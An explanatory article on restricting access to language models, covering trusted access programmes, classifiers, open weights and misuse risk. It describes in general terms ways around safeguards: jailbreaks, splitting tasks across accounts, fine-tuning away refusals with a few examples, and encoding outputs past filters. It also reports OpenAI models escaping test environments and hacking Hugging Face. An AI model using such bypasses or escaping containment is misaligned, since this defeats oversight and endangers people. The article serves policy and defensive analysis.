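# Access restrictions as a means of controlling language models

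## What restricting access to a language model means

A language model is a computer program that answers text with text, including computer code. Training sets a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model and change it. Restricting access to a language model means limiting who can reach it, from where, how much, or through what interface. Developers have done this with some of their strongest models, and in 2026 the US government began to do it too. That June, the American developer OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the Trump administration had approved, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Its rival Anthropic took two models offline after a directive barred foreign nationals from using them.

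How far a restriction can hold depends first on where the model's weights are. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers. Users reach it through a website or an application programming interface (API), a set format for programs to exchange requests and answers, and they never receive the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a set of guidelines from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that a provider can publish a hosted model's weights at any time, but nobody can recall them afterwards.

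The interface also restricts what a user can see and change. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside testers' access into three grades. With black-box access, a tester sends requests and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities behind its choice of words. White-box access gives a full view and lets the tester train the model further. Even with grey-box access, an outsider can use those probabilities to work out details of the model's size and design.

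### From staff-only use to open weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from systems that only the developer can access to systems whose components are all public. Providers have since added intermediate levels, mainly by checking users' identities. Six forms cover most current practice.

| Form of access | Who can use the model | What the provider gives up at this step |
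|---|---|---|
| Staff only | The provider's employees | Nothing yet |
| Named partners | Organisations the provider picks one by one | Direct supervision of the people at the keyboard |
| Trusted access programme | Anyone who passes identity and other checks | Its own choice of each customer |
| General hosted use | Anyone who can open an account | Reliable knowledge of who is behind an account |
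| Hosted use with fine-tuning | Customers who also train their own version | A model that behaves the same for everyone |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | Sight of requests, volume limits, bans and withdrawal |

The middle steps vary widely in size. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, began with about 50 participants. It added 150 more in June 2026, some of them in power, water and healthcare, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). A trusted access programme, which gives verified users capabilities withheld from the public, can be much larger. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

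In the first five forms, the weights stay on servers that the provider controls, so the provider keeps its main powers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists these as monitoring use, limiting the rate of requests, investigating abuse, cutting off users, updating the safeguards and retiring the model. Starting with a few customers makes those powers easier to use. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends beginning with selected customers on a hosted API, where the provider can update or shut down every running copy with little disruption if a problem turns up.

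Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, complicates this. Some providers sell it as a service: customers send in examples and get a version of the model adjusted to them. The adjusted weights remain on the provider's servers, but the model may now behave in ways the provider never wanted. A few dozen harmful examples can be enough to undo a model's training to refuse, according to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers. A provider that hosts the model can screen the examples, test the adjusted model and close the account, whereas Toh and Jain observe that the same attack on open weights is neither detectable nor revocable.

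Some developers choose an option between the last two steps by letting only approved people download the weights. Solaiman considers this a barrier, but a technically unreliable one, because the developer cannot fully monitor whether recipients share the files. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked only 12 days after its developer first offered it as a hosted service. A provider can also plan to move down the whole table. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI first had vetted security partners test its model GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then opened wider access and an API, and then published the weights.

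### Three layers of control

An access restriction determines only who can send a request to a language model. Two further layers control what happens to the request afterwards.

Service safeguards are the filters, monitoring and account bans that a provider applies to a model running on its own servers. They rely mainly on classifiers, separate models that flag or block harmful requests and answers. The Frontier Model Forum describes several ways to build one. The simplest is to give the text to a general language model and ask whether it is harmful. A provider can also train a model only for this task, which costs more to develop but less to run. A third option is a probe, a small, cheap classifier that reads the main model's internal calculations instead of its words. When a classifier flags something, the provider can block the answer, end the session, send the case to a human reviewer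 or, in severe cases, contact the police. Users can get around a classifier by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces or spreading it over several accounts.

Model-level control is built into the weights. Most of it consists of training the model to refuse certain requests, which developers do after the main training. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and it may be as simple as rewording the request or presenting it as part of a story. Developers can instead leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Tse and colleagues rate this among the most durable defences, since nobody can reactivate an ability that the model never learned. But a user who already has the missing information can paste it into the request, and the model may be able to work with it.

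Dual use also makes filtering difficult, because the same knowledge can serve both harmless and harmful ends. Data about pathogens helps a model assist with vaccines but might also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Finding a software flaw is likewise the first step both to repairing it and to exploiting it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives dual use as the reason the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work and the reason it offers verified professionals fewer blocks.

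Service safeguards exist only while the provider hosts the model. Tse and colleagues make this point about their own earlier guidelines, which were written for hosted models and relied on identity checks, limits on API inputs and outputs, and oversight of how customers deploy the model. All three need the provider to sit between the user and the model. Once the weights are public, only model-level control is left, and anyone who has the weights can try to train it away.

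"Access restriction alone" therefore means the first layer, a gate, without the filters of the second layer or the trained refusals of the third. Hardly any real programme works this way, and trusted access programmes change several layers at once, so the effect of the gate is hard to measure. Under OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), classifiers block verified security workers less often, which weakens the second layer, and a smaller group gets a version of the model with extra training to be more permissive, which weakens the third. Anthropic likewise described Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of defenders, as the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5 with safeguards lifted in some areas. These programmes rely more on the gate, although both companies still monitor use after granting access.

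### Three risks

People who argue about access restrictions often have different dangers in mind. One is misuse, where a person does harm with the model's help. Another is the spread of capabilities beyond the provider's control, which can happen when a thief copies the weights, a rival trains its own model on the model's answers (distillation), or the provider publishes the weights. A third is that the model may take harmful action on its own, even without a malicious user.

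All three layers address misuse. An access restriction reduces the number of people who could misuse the model, classifiers and bans deal with those who still get access, and refusals are a last obstacle.

An access restriction gives partial protection against the spread of a model's capabilities. It keeps the weights out of customers' hands and reduces the number of accounts through which a rival could collect answers, and monitoring may reveal someone collecting them in bulk. Neither measure prevents theft of the weights. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scores the published safety policies of twelve companies, accordingly treats protection against theft as a matter of information security, separate from safeguards against misuse. Model-level control can still limit what spreads after a theft if it keeps knowledge out of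 the weights, but a thief can remove refusals.

Access restrictions are least relevant to the model's own actions, because even the narrowest form of access leaves the model running. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped from the company's internal test environments and hacked into part of Hugging Face, a large online repository for AI models and code (Johnson, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, 2026). Giving fewer customers access would not have prevented this. The relevant measure is containment, which limits what a running model can reach, such as networks, files and passwords. (Frontier Model Forum counts such limits as a kind of access control, but they restrict the model rather than its users.) The other two layers can also help. Classifiers can monitor a model's actions for signs that it is breaking its instructions, and OpenAI trained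 GPT-6 Cyber partly on a simulation of the Hugging Face incident to teach it to stay within the systems it had permission to use.

Narrow access presumably helps a little even against loss of control, since fewer copies of the model run in fewer places, but how much is unclear. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks because they see no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse than hosted release does. Measures against it are also the least developed. Stelling and colleagues found that companies mostly described open research directions instead of a plan.

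### One request from two senders

Suppose a security engineer at a hospital learns of a serious flaw in a program on the hospital's servers. The engineer installs the fix and, to check that it works, asks a language model to analyse the flaw and write a small program that exploits it on a test machine. An extortionist who locks hospitals' files and demands a ransom sends the same request, word for word.

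If only named partners can use the model, neither the engineer nor the extortionist gets in unless the hospital is a partner. If the model is open to general hosted use, both have accounts and the first layer doesn't distinguish them. A trusted access programme begins to. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the engineer's hospital could apply for the lowest of three tiers, which is open to security teams. The hospital would supply its registration details and a description of the work, and the applicant would show photo identification. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The extortionist would have to forge papers or use the engineer's account. Stolen accounts are an obvious weak point, so both companies have been tightening their sign-in rules. From 15 December 2026, even Anthropic's lowest tier requires a login method that resists phishing.

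When the engineer's and the extortionist's requests reach the classifier with no verified identity attached, they are identical, so the provider has to treat them alike. OpenAI published a demonstration with nearly the same request. With the ordinary version of GPT-5.5, either the chat was flagged or the model declined to write the exploit and offered a tool to check for affected software versions instead. That stops the extortionist but also leaves the engineer without the test. For a verified user, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. When the user then asked for an attack on a live target, the model declined, and only the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber went ahead.

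An extortionist on a stolen account would at first get the same help as the engineer. Their later requests would differ, because an extortionist needs to steal passwords, stay hidden in a network and break into other people's systems. OpenAI's safeguards still block those activities for verified users. Anthropic prohibits extortion in every tier, keeps data to look for misuse, and can withdraw access at any time. It also prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, but that rule won't catch extortionists who keep their intent to themselves.

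Without the classifier, the model can only use its trained refusals to separate the extortionist from the engineer, and it must base them on the text alone. If the extortionist adds a sentence about working in hospital security, the model's weights give it no way to check the claim. The developer could train the model to refuse all such requests, or leave the knowledge of how to exploit flaws out of its training, but either choice would also prevent the engineer from getting help.

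With open weights, the engineer is in some ways better off because she can run the model on the hospital's own machines without sending details of its systems to anyone. The extortionist can also run the model privately. Fine-tuning away the refusals takes some skill, but Tse and colleagues note that one capable team can do it and post the result for everyone else to download. Running the largest models still takes expensive hardware, which keeps some people out. People who have the hardware don't need an account that the provider could close, and the provider never sees their requests.

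## Arguments for restricting access, and arguments that it is not enough

A provider that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can later change who may use the model and how. Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, built a general case for hosting on this fact in *Structured Access* (2022). Developers who worried about harm had mostly debated which research results to publish. Shevlane wanted them to think about how people interact with a model, and proposed that people use it without receiving the weights, under rules the developer can enforce. His main early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users could reach through an API.

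### Structured access

Structured access combines use controls with controls on modification and reproduction. Use controls determine who may use the model, for what purpose and how much. Modification and reproduction controls keep users from altering the model, or building their own version, to escape the use controls. Each set is weak without the other. If a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and then publishes the weights, users can train the refusals away. If a developer vets every user and one of them copies the model, that user can give it to people the developer hasn't vetted.

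Use controls can be built into the software or into the procedure for granting access. A developer that doesn't want its language model used for medical diagnosis could apply a software-level control by removing medical texts from the training data. It could instead apply a procedural control by vetting users and turning away anyone who wants the model for diagnosis. The procedural control keeps the medical knowledge available to other users, such as a translator of patient leaflets. It is also easier to change, since the developer can rewrite a rule in a day but would have to retrain the model to restore the knowledge.

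Shevlane's central idea is that a model is both information and a tool. The weights are a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and they can also run it on a suitable computer to do practical work. Hosting the model gives users the tool without the information they would need to rebuild it. He compares this to a keycard that opens some of the rooms in a building.

Shevlane argues that developers cannot make know-how safe by publishing most of it and withholding the dangerous part. Know-how has many applications, good and bad, and there is "no sweet spot" at which users know enough for the good applications only. Partial publication does work for facts such as medical records, where an owner can reveal some and conceal others. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot whose makers at Microsoft worried that its answers were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece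 of code that it needed to produce text. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but users who found a replacement online had the complete chatbot, including its offensive answers.

Published information also can't be taken back, and its recipients can pass it on, whereas a provider can withdraw or narrow hosted access. In a shorter essay, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects are already irreversible by the time they become apparent. This seems the most persuasive part of his case because it doesn't require the developer to predict every misuse before release, though somebody still has to notice the misuse. Withdrawing access also can't undo what users have already done with the model's answers, including training another model on them.

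Shevlane also considered ways to protect a model that runs on the user's own hardware. A developer can encrypt the weights so that the model works well only with a secret key, or make the model so sensitive to changes that fine-tuning ruins it. He called this an uphill struggle and preferred hosting. Protecting such models has not become much easier. Tse and colleagues report in 2026 that current safeguards for released weights typically fail against the full range of changes a user can make.

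When apc linked to Shevlane's essay on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, a commenter pointed out that monitoring a hosted model thoroughly takes a lot of labour, and that people with prohibited purposes have good reason to hide them. Providers have since automated much of the labour with classifiers, but hidden purposes remain a problem.

### Who holds the keys

Shevlane himself addresses the criticism that structured access centralises power. Companies that sell AI services would decide who gets which capabilities, and the public might have little way to hold them to account.

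He replies that developers need not decide alone. Governments could set rules for access, much as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to minors, or developers could leave the decisions to a neutral third party. Toh and Jain go further and argue that regulators should run the access tiers.

Shevlane also doubts that publishing a model distributes power. People who download the weights can use the model as they like, but they have no say in how others use it. If "democratising" AI means that users can shape the rules together, open release may even get in the way, because it leaves no place to apply those rules. A tool that everyone can have also doesn't necessarily help the least powerful most. Handcuffs are widely available, yet they mainly help the police, who have legal authority to use them. Similarly, an employee with access to AI surveillance tools can't simply use them to monitor the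 boss.

The handcuffs comparison suits surveillance, where a tool is most useful to people who already have authority, but it suits cybersecurity less well. A small hospital without a security team has a lot to gain from a model that finds flaws in its software, yet a list of chosen partners tends to leave out such organisations.

Outside governance had mixed results in 2026. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), an essay from a Washington think tank, restates the objection after Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations and the US government then imposed export controls on its successors. It warns that a government can use such controls to discipline companies it dislikes, and that foreign customers have now seen that the US can cut off their access. Government involvement in this case moved power from a company to a state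 rather than creating the shared governance Shevlane had in mind. The essay concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

OpenAI has tried to answer the objection in the design of its trusted access programme. In April 2026 it wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised clear, objective criteria and increasingly automated checks. But according to a help page for the programme, now called Daybreak, OpenAI also weighs an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. An identity document can't show that, so someone at the company has to judge it or write software to do so.

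### What the model adds to what people already have

Even if the people who control access can be trusted, a restriction prevents harm only if those it keeps out can't do the same thing another way. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) bases a test for open-weight models on this idea. The test considers a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what hosted models and older tools such as web search already make possible. For example, a model that repeats what Wikipedia says about a pathogen adds very little risk.

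The test has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open-weight models, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then presents evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, estimates how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Those six studies may still be correct, but none is enough on its own to show that open release had made society less safe.

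They then assessed two cases and found a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the same tools to find and repair flaws first, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open-weight models. They found a considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photo editing had long made such images possible, but open image models let people without any skill make them of a specific person on an ordinary phone. Providers of hosted image models could block such requests, but users of open models could easily get around the block.

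The finding about software flaws dates from February 2024, long before Mythos, and should not be applied to current models. One of its stated assumptions is that defenders will keep better access to the best tools than attackers have. That assumption now works better as a policy goal than as a statement of fact, and trusted access programmes are an attempt to make it true.

*International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a high-level consensus that marginal risk is the right measure for open models, but choosing the baseline is hard. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that the baseline might be a world without current AI systems, a world with competitors' systems, or one that also includes the company's own earlier models. If companies may also count the models they expect from competitors, each can justify being reckless by saying that the others will be. The paper also warns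 that percentage increases can mislead, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Judging each new model against those already on the market can also hide growth in total risk, because every release passes if each is only slightly riskier than the last. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a slippery slope. It objects especially to judging a new open-weight model by the previous one, because nobody can withdraw the previous one if the comparison proves mistaken. Tse and colleagues likewise want developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time.

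*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers still use different baselines. Stelling and colleagues criticise Microsoft's safety framework because its risk assessment takes into account what other available models, including open-weight ones, can already do. Microsoft's level of caution therefore depends on how cautious other developers are.

The most useful way to assess access restrictions is to compare two ways of releasing the same model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that this means examining how well the restricted version's defences work, since hosting a model doesn't by itself make it safe. The result also depends on when the comparison is made, because a restriction may prevent a great deal of harm in the month of release and almost none once a rival has published an equally capable model.

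### Time to adapt

Helen Toner starts from that expiry date in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025). She was replying to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from malicious actors indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models. She agrees with them that capable models could help terrorists attack power grids or make biological weapons, but argues that restrictions cannot hold for long.

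Toner's reason is that training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while reproducing any given level of ability gets cheaper, often so quickly that a task which needed a world-class computing cluster runs on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Regulators concerned with the frontier can concentrate on a few very large projects, but to control a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to attack a power grid, they have to watch more and more people as the cost falls. She asks readers to imagine that making a nuclear weapon took less uranium each year. Eventually inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

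So she treats the gap between the best models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For cyberattacks, preparation might mean helping operators of power and water systems rework their security, and building the newest models into defensive software. For biological threats, it might mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and investing in vaccines that work against many pathogens.

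Society can lengthen the buffer either by forecasting a dangerous ability earlier or by restricting access to delay its spread. Toner therefore supports the common practice of keeping the newest models private for months or years before open equivalents appear, but she objects to restriction as a permanent solution.

Project Glasswing comes close to applying this argument directly. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the project's explicit goal was to let defenders get ahead before similar abilities spread to less responsible actors. The value of this head start depends on what defenders can do with it. The Stimson Center observes that finding flaws with Mythos doesn't repair them, and that the people and systems that handle repairs already struggle with the number of reports. If patching is the bottleneck, six more months of restricted access may uncover more flaws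 without greatly reducing the number left unpatched.

The Stimson Center also argues that restriction takes money and attention away from resilience. That is plausible for government budgets and political attention, but less convincing when a company delays a release, since the delay takes nothing from a water utility's budget. The objection is weaker against Toner's position than against indefinite restriction, because she sees no purpose in a delay unless someone uses the time.

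Toner sets two limits on the argument. First, progress may be so fast, or the necessary repairs so slow, that the buffer is too short to prevent a catastrophe. Second, the argument applies only to misuse. She is much less hopeful that adaptation would help against harmful action by the model itself, because societies have long experience of adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than people.

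### An illustration with numbers

The figures in this example are invented only to show how the arguments fit together. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model if they could. Of these, 950 are casual and would do 1 unit of harm each. The other 50 are determined and would do 10 units each. With no controls, they would do 950 + 500 = 1,450 units of harm in total.

An access restriction that stops all casual misusers and none of the determined ones keeps out 95% of misusers but prevents only about 66% of the harm. A second scenario adds service safeguards that block nine in ten attempts, and assumes each person tries once.

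| Controls | Harm that remains |
|---|---|
| None | 1,450 |
| Access restriction only | 500 |
| Service safeguards only | 145 |
| Access restriction and service safeguards | 50 |
| Both, but everyone can switch to an equally capable open-weight model | About 1,450 |

The gate prevents 950 units on its own but only another 95 once the safeguards are in place, so its benefit depends on what else the provider does.

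The share of harm the gate prevents also depends heavily on how unevenly the harm is spread among misusers. If each determined misuser would do 100 units of harm instead of 10, the total rises to 5,950 and the gate alone prevents only 16% of it. When a handful of people could do most of the damage, the number of people a restriction keeps out is a poor measure of its value.

Assuming a single attempt overstates how well the safeguards work. Suppose each determined misuser can try seven times, each try has an independent one-in-ten chance of success, and one success is enough to do the full harm. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%, so about 26 of the 50 get through and the remaining harm is about 260 units instead of 50. If the provider closes each account after three blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 27% and the harm to about 136 units. But this works only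 if the banned person can't open another account. An identity check helps with this, even against people who passed it the first time, because a second identity is harder to get than a second email address.

The last row of the table also depends on the strong assumption that everyone can use the open-weight model, either on their own hardware or through a company that hosts it without safeguards. If only the 50 determined misusers can use it, they do their 500 units of harm and the gate still prevents the other 950. If the open model is weaker than the restricted one, the gate would have some value even against the determined misusers.

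Real providers can make such estimates with better inputs. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a developer that uses a model to estimate the risk from how much its assistant helps misusers, and doesn't release the assistant if the estimate is above a fixed threshold. After release, testers keep looking for new ways around the safeguards, including on black markets and social media. The developer must respond before the estimate crosses the threshold, usually by repairing the safeguard and in an extreme case by restricting access. This sequence differs from Glasswing's, where restriction came first, and it suits a developer that is fairly confident in its safeguards at the start.

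### When the request doesn't reveal the purpose

The illustration assumes that safeguards can recognise misuse, but they often can't when the work is dual-use. The hospital engineer and the extortionist, for example, made the same request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) notes that a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" is ambiguous in the same way. The company's rules still depend on the user's purpose, since its help page *Trusted Access for Cyber* prohibits dual-use activity "carried out with malicious intent".

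*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues that better filters alone won't solve the dilemma, because they still depend entirely on the user's word. Resistance to jailbreaks doesn't help either, because an extortionist doesn't need a jailbreak to ask an ordinary question.

Wybitul's solution is to use facts about the user that are hard to fake. The provider sorts sensitive topics into categories and decides what proof each one requires, perhaps an identity check for moderately sensitive topics and a professional safety certificate for the riskiest. A classifier detects the category of an answer, and the system checks whether the user has the required credentials. Wybitul put the price of commercial identity checks at under $2 per user. He offered the scheme as a concept and did not test it, though the cybersecurity programmes of 2026 take a similar approach.

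Offering verification for requests that a provider already refuses leaves honest users no worse off, since they can accept the refusal as before or prove who they are. But some honest users lose out if the provider starts to demand proof for requests it currently answers. Wybitul estimated that a deliberately crude system, which demands verification for every question about pathogens, would affect about 0.85% of all requests to a general-purpose model. It would presumably affect a large share of the questions biologists ask.

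An identity check provides evidence about a person's likely purpose, but like the text of a request, it doesn't reveal intent. It also makes misuse riskier, because investigators would know whom to look for. Relying on identity checks therefore assumes that people with credentials are much less likely to do harm, and that the person at the keyboard is the one who was verified. The first assumption fails for an employee who turns against their employer, and the second fails when someone uses a stolen account.

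Account-level monitoring covers part of this gap, since users' later requests may reveal their purpose, but it works only if the provider can see those requests. In its April announcement, OpenAI warned that its more permissive models may come with limits for customers whose data it doesn't keep and for those who connect through another company's platform. Many businesses want that privacy. Wybitul adds that a system linking real names to sensitive questions creates a risk of surveillance and leaks, and that certificates available only in some countries would shut out legitimate researchers elsewhere.

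### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

A person can also get around a filter that judges each answer separately by combining acceptable answers into something the provider would have refused. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) showed this in general terms in *LLM Censorship*. If the person asks for the parts in separate conversations, a filter that examines one conversation at a time can't check them together.

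They also proved a stricter result about systems that filter a model's output by its meaning. If the model can follow any instruction to rewrite its answer in a reversible code, and the filter has no information about which code the user can read, then any harmless-looking answer might be an encoded harmful one. A filter that required certainty would have to allow everything or block everything.

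This result rules out a guarantee, but a filter that catches most attempts is still useful. The result also rests on demanding assumptions, which Glukhov and colleagues discuss. The models of 2023 often made mistakes when following such instructions, though this is less of an obstacle for current ones. More important for the argument about parts, the person has to know which parts are needed and how they fit together. For example, a person can assemble a forbidden text from single letters only if they already know the text. The danger is therefore greatest from people who know enough to plan the whole but not enough to make every part, so it comes more from the 50 determined misusers in the illustration than from the 950 casual ones.

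Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat the matter as a security problem and use access controls and user monitoring. Monitoring an account over weeks can reveal that separate requests together serve a harmful purpose. Wybitul's scheme would also require credentials for the sensitive parts, so clever phrasing would no longer be enough to obtain them. Neither measure helps if the person gets some parts from one provider and the rest from another, or from an open-weight model. Some parts may also be needed for so much harmless work that no provider could reasonably require credentials for them.

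Both arguments are therefore stronger against filters without a gate than against gates. They also show why a gate without monitoring is weak, since users are vetted only once, when they apply, and evidence of misuse tends to appear later.

### The Open-Weight Paradox

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, April 2026) argues more directly against restriction, saying that limiting access to open-weight models may hide risks without reducing them. Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, writes from the perspective of countries that can't train frontier models. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those have the specialised chips that AI needs. For most other countries, downloading weights is one of the few ways to run a capable model without sending data abroad.

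If rich countries restrict such models and offer no supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to unofficial channels, depend more on foreign cloud companies, or switch to suppliers outside Western rules. As evidence, he cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisation had prohibited.

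This evidence is rather indirect, because neither finding measures what would-be misusers do when a provider restricts a particular model. The smuggling shows that some people evade chip controls, but not how many chips the controls kept out. The employees in the survey were using public AI tools against their employer's wishes, and the provider of a hosted tool can still see and police what they do. Whether would-be misusers move elsewhere depends on whether something comparable exists, as in the last row of the table above.

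Gomes's second argument concerns fine-tuning. He cites experiments in which researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. They did this both to Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and, through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, to the hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo. He concludes that restricting the distribution of weights does not fix the more fundamental weakness.

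The experiment shows that hosting a model is not enough to make it safe, but it is a much weaker argument against restricting weights. Fine-tuning is an extra service that a provider can police or refuse to offer, and Shevlane had already suggested in 2022 that developers vet proposed modifications. Kapoor and colleagues, who are generally sympathetic to open models, observe that hosted fine-tuning tends to be more restrictive and stays within what the developer allows. Even when an attack succeeds, the provider still controls the altered model, which it would not if the weights had been downloaded. The experiment therefore supports treating fine-tuning as a separate level of access, with its own checks.

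Gomes compares model weights with strong encryption, which the US government failed to contain with export rules in the 1990s because people could copy the code. The comparison fits weights that are already public, but not weights kept on the provider's servers, unless someone steals them or a rival publishes an equivalent.

He would rather place controls in the chips. Secure hardware could record large training runs, tie the most capable models to registered machines and report regularly to an international authority modelled on the one for nuclear energy. He acknowledges that older chips would stay outside the system for years and that governments could abuse it for surveillance. But his proposed logging rule applies only to training runs that use more than a certain amount of computing, and he stresses that the most dangerous modifications need hardly any. He doesn't address the fact that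 logging would therefore miss the ten-example attack he uses to show why other controls fail.

The disagreement with Shevlane is smaller than the title suggests. Gomes accepts that access limits can reduce real risks, especially for extreme capabilities, and claims only that the gain may disappear where people have no governed alternative. One alternative he considers is monitored cloud services with subsidised access, which he expects to keep a larger share of use where someone can audit it. Structured access that outsiders could afford would come close to that. Identity checks and account monitoring can make such a service safe enough to open widely, but people who need to work offline, lack the required papers or don't trust a foreign company with their data would still be left out and have good reasons to want the weights.

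## Tests of safeguards on hosted models and in released weights

Once someone has an account, restrictions on who can get one no longer affect their requests. The answers they can get then depend on the service's safeguards and on what the model learned in training. Researchers test both by asking for harmful answers, as an attacker would, and counting how many they get. The most detailed results concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

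### How a classifier system works

Anthropic has described its classifiers in more detail than most providers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the system should block and what it should allow. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of school chemistry and common medicines but forbids help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes example questions and answers for both the allowed and the forbidden content. Software translates and rewords the examples and adds imitations of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise a forbidden subject in many forms. If a new danger appears, the developer can edit the list and train new classifiers without retraining the main model.

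The 2025 system has two classifiers. An input classifier checks the request before the model answers. An output classifier estimates, after every token (a word or part of a word) the model writes, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the service cuts the answer off. The service can therefore display harmless answers as the model writes them, without first checking the whole text.

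A classifier with a stricter threshold blocks more harmful answers but also more harmless ones, so a useful test measures both rates. It should also measure the extra computation required, because these classifiers are language models that the provider has to run.

A fourth measure is how many hours experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to most of the harmful questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because an untrained person who wants to make a weapon needs many correct answers and can't tell which ones are wrong. After someone finds a universal jailbreak, most later attempts succeed until the provider repairs the flaw, so attempts no longer have the independent one-in-ten chance of success assumed in the earlier numerical illustration.

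### Paid attackers

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten test questions about weapons. About 183 people actively took part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). An answer counted as a success if it contained at least half the detail expected from a model without safeguards.

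None of the testers' 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required the same detail as an unprotected model would give, no report succeeded on more than five, and the best tester reached six by combining several reports. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let the service send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

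Sharma and colleagues use the best tester's result to estimate the effect on a long project. If someone needs detailed answers for ten steps and has an independent 60% chance at each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They offer the calculation only as an illustration, and assuming independence probably overstates the safeguards' effect, since a person who fails at one step can try again or look for the answer elsewhere.

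The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make a product nearly useless. Anthropic then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted subjects. This version blocked 95% of computer-generated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, while the same model with only its trained refusals blocked 14%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and needed 23.7% more computing power. But the paid testers never attacked this version, so the thousands of hours of human testing and the low refusal rate describe different systems.

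The classifiers did far more than the trained refusals. In a sample of the testers' attempts, 16% succeeded against a model with no safeguards and 14% against one trained to refuse. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. (Even the unprotected model's figure is low, probably because testers had changed their questions so much to get past the classifiers that the answers were often no longer useful.)

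### A cheaper system in 2026

Further testing exposed a weakness in the 2025 design. The output classifier did not receive the user's request, and some answers look harmless without it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the request. This made the system more robust but increased the computation it required by half.

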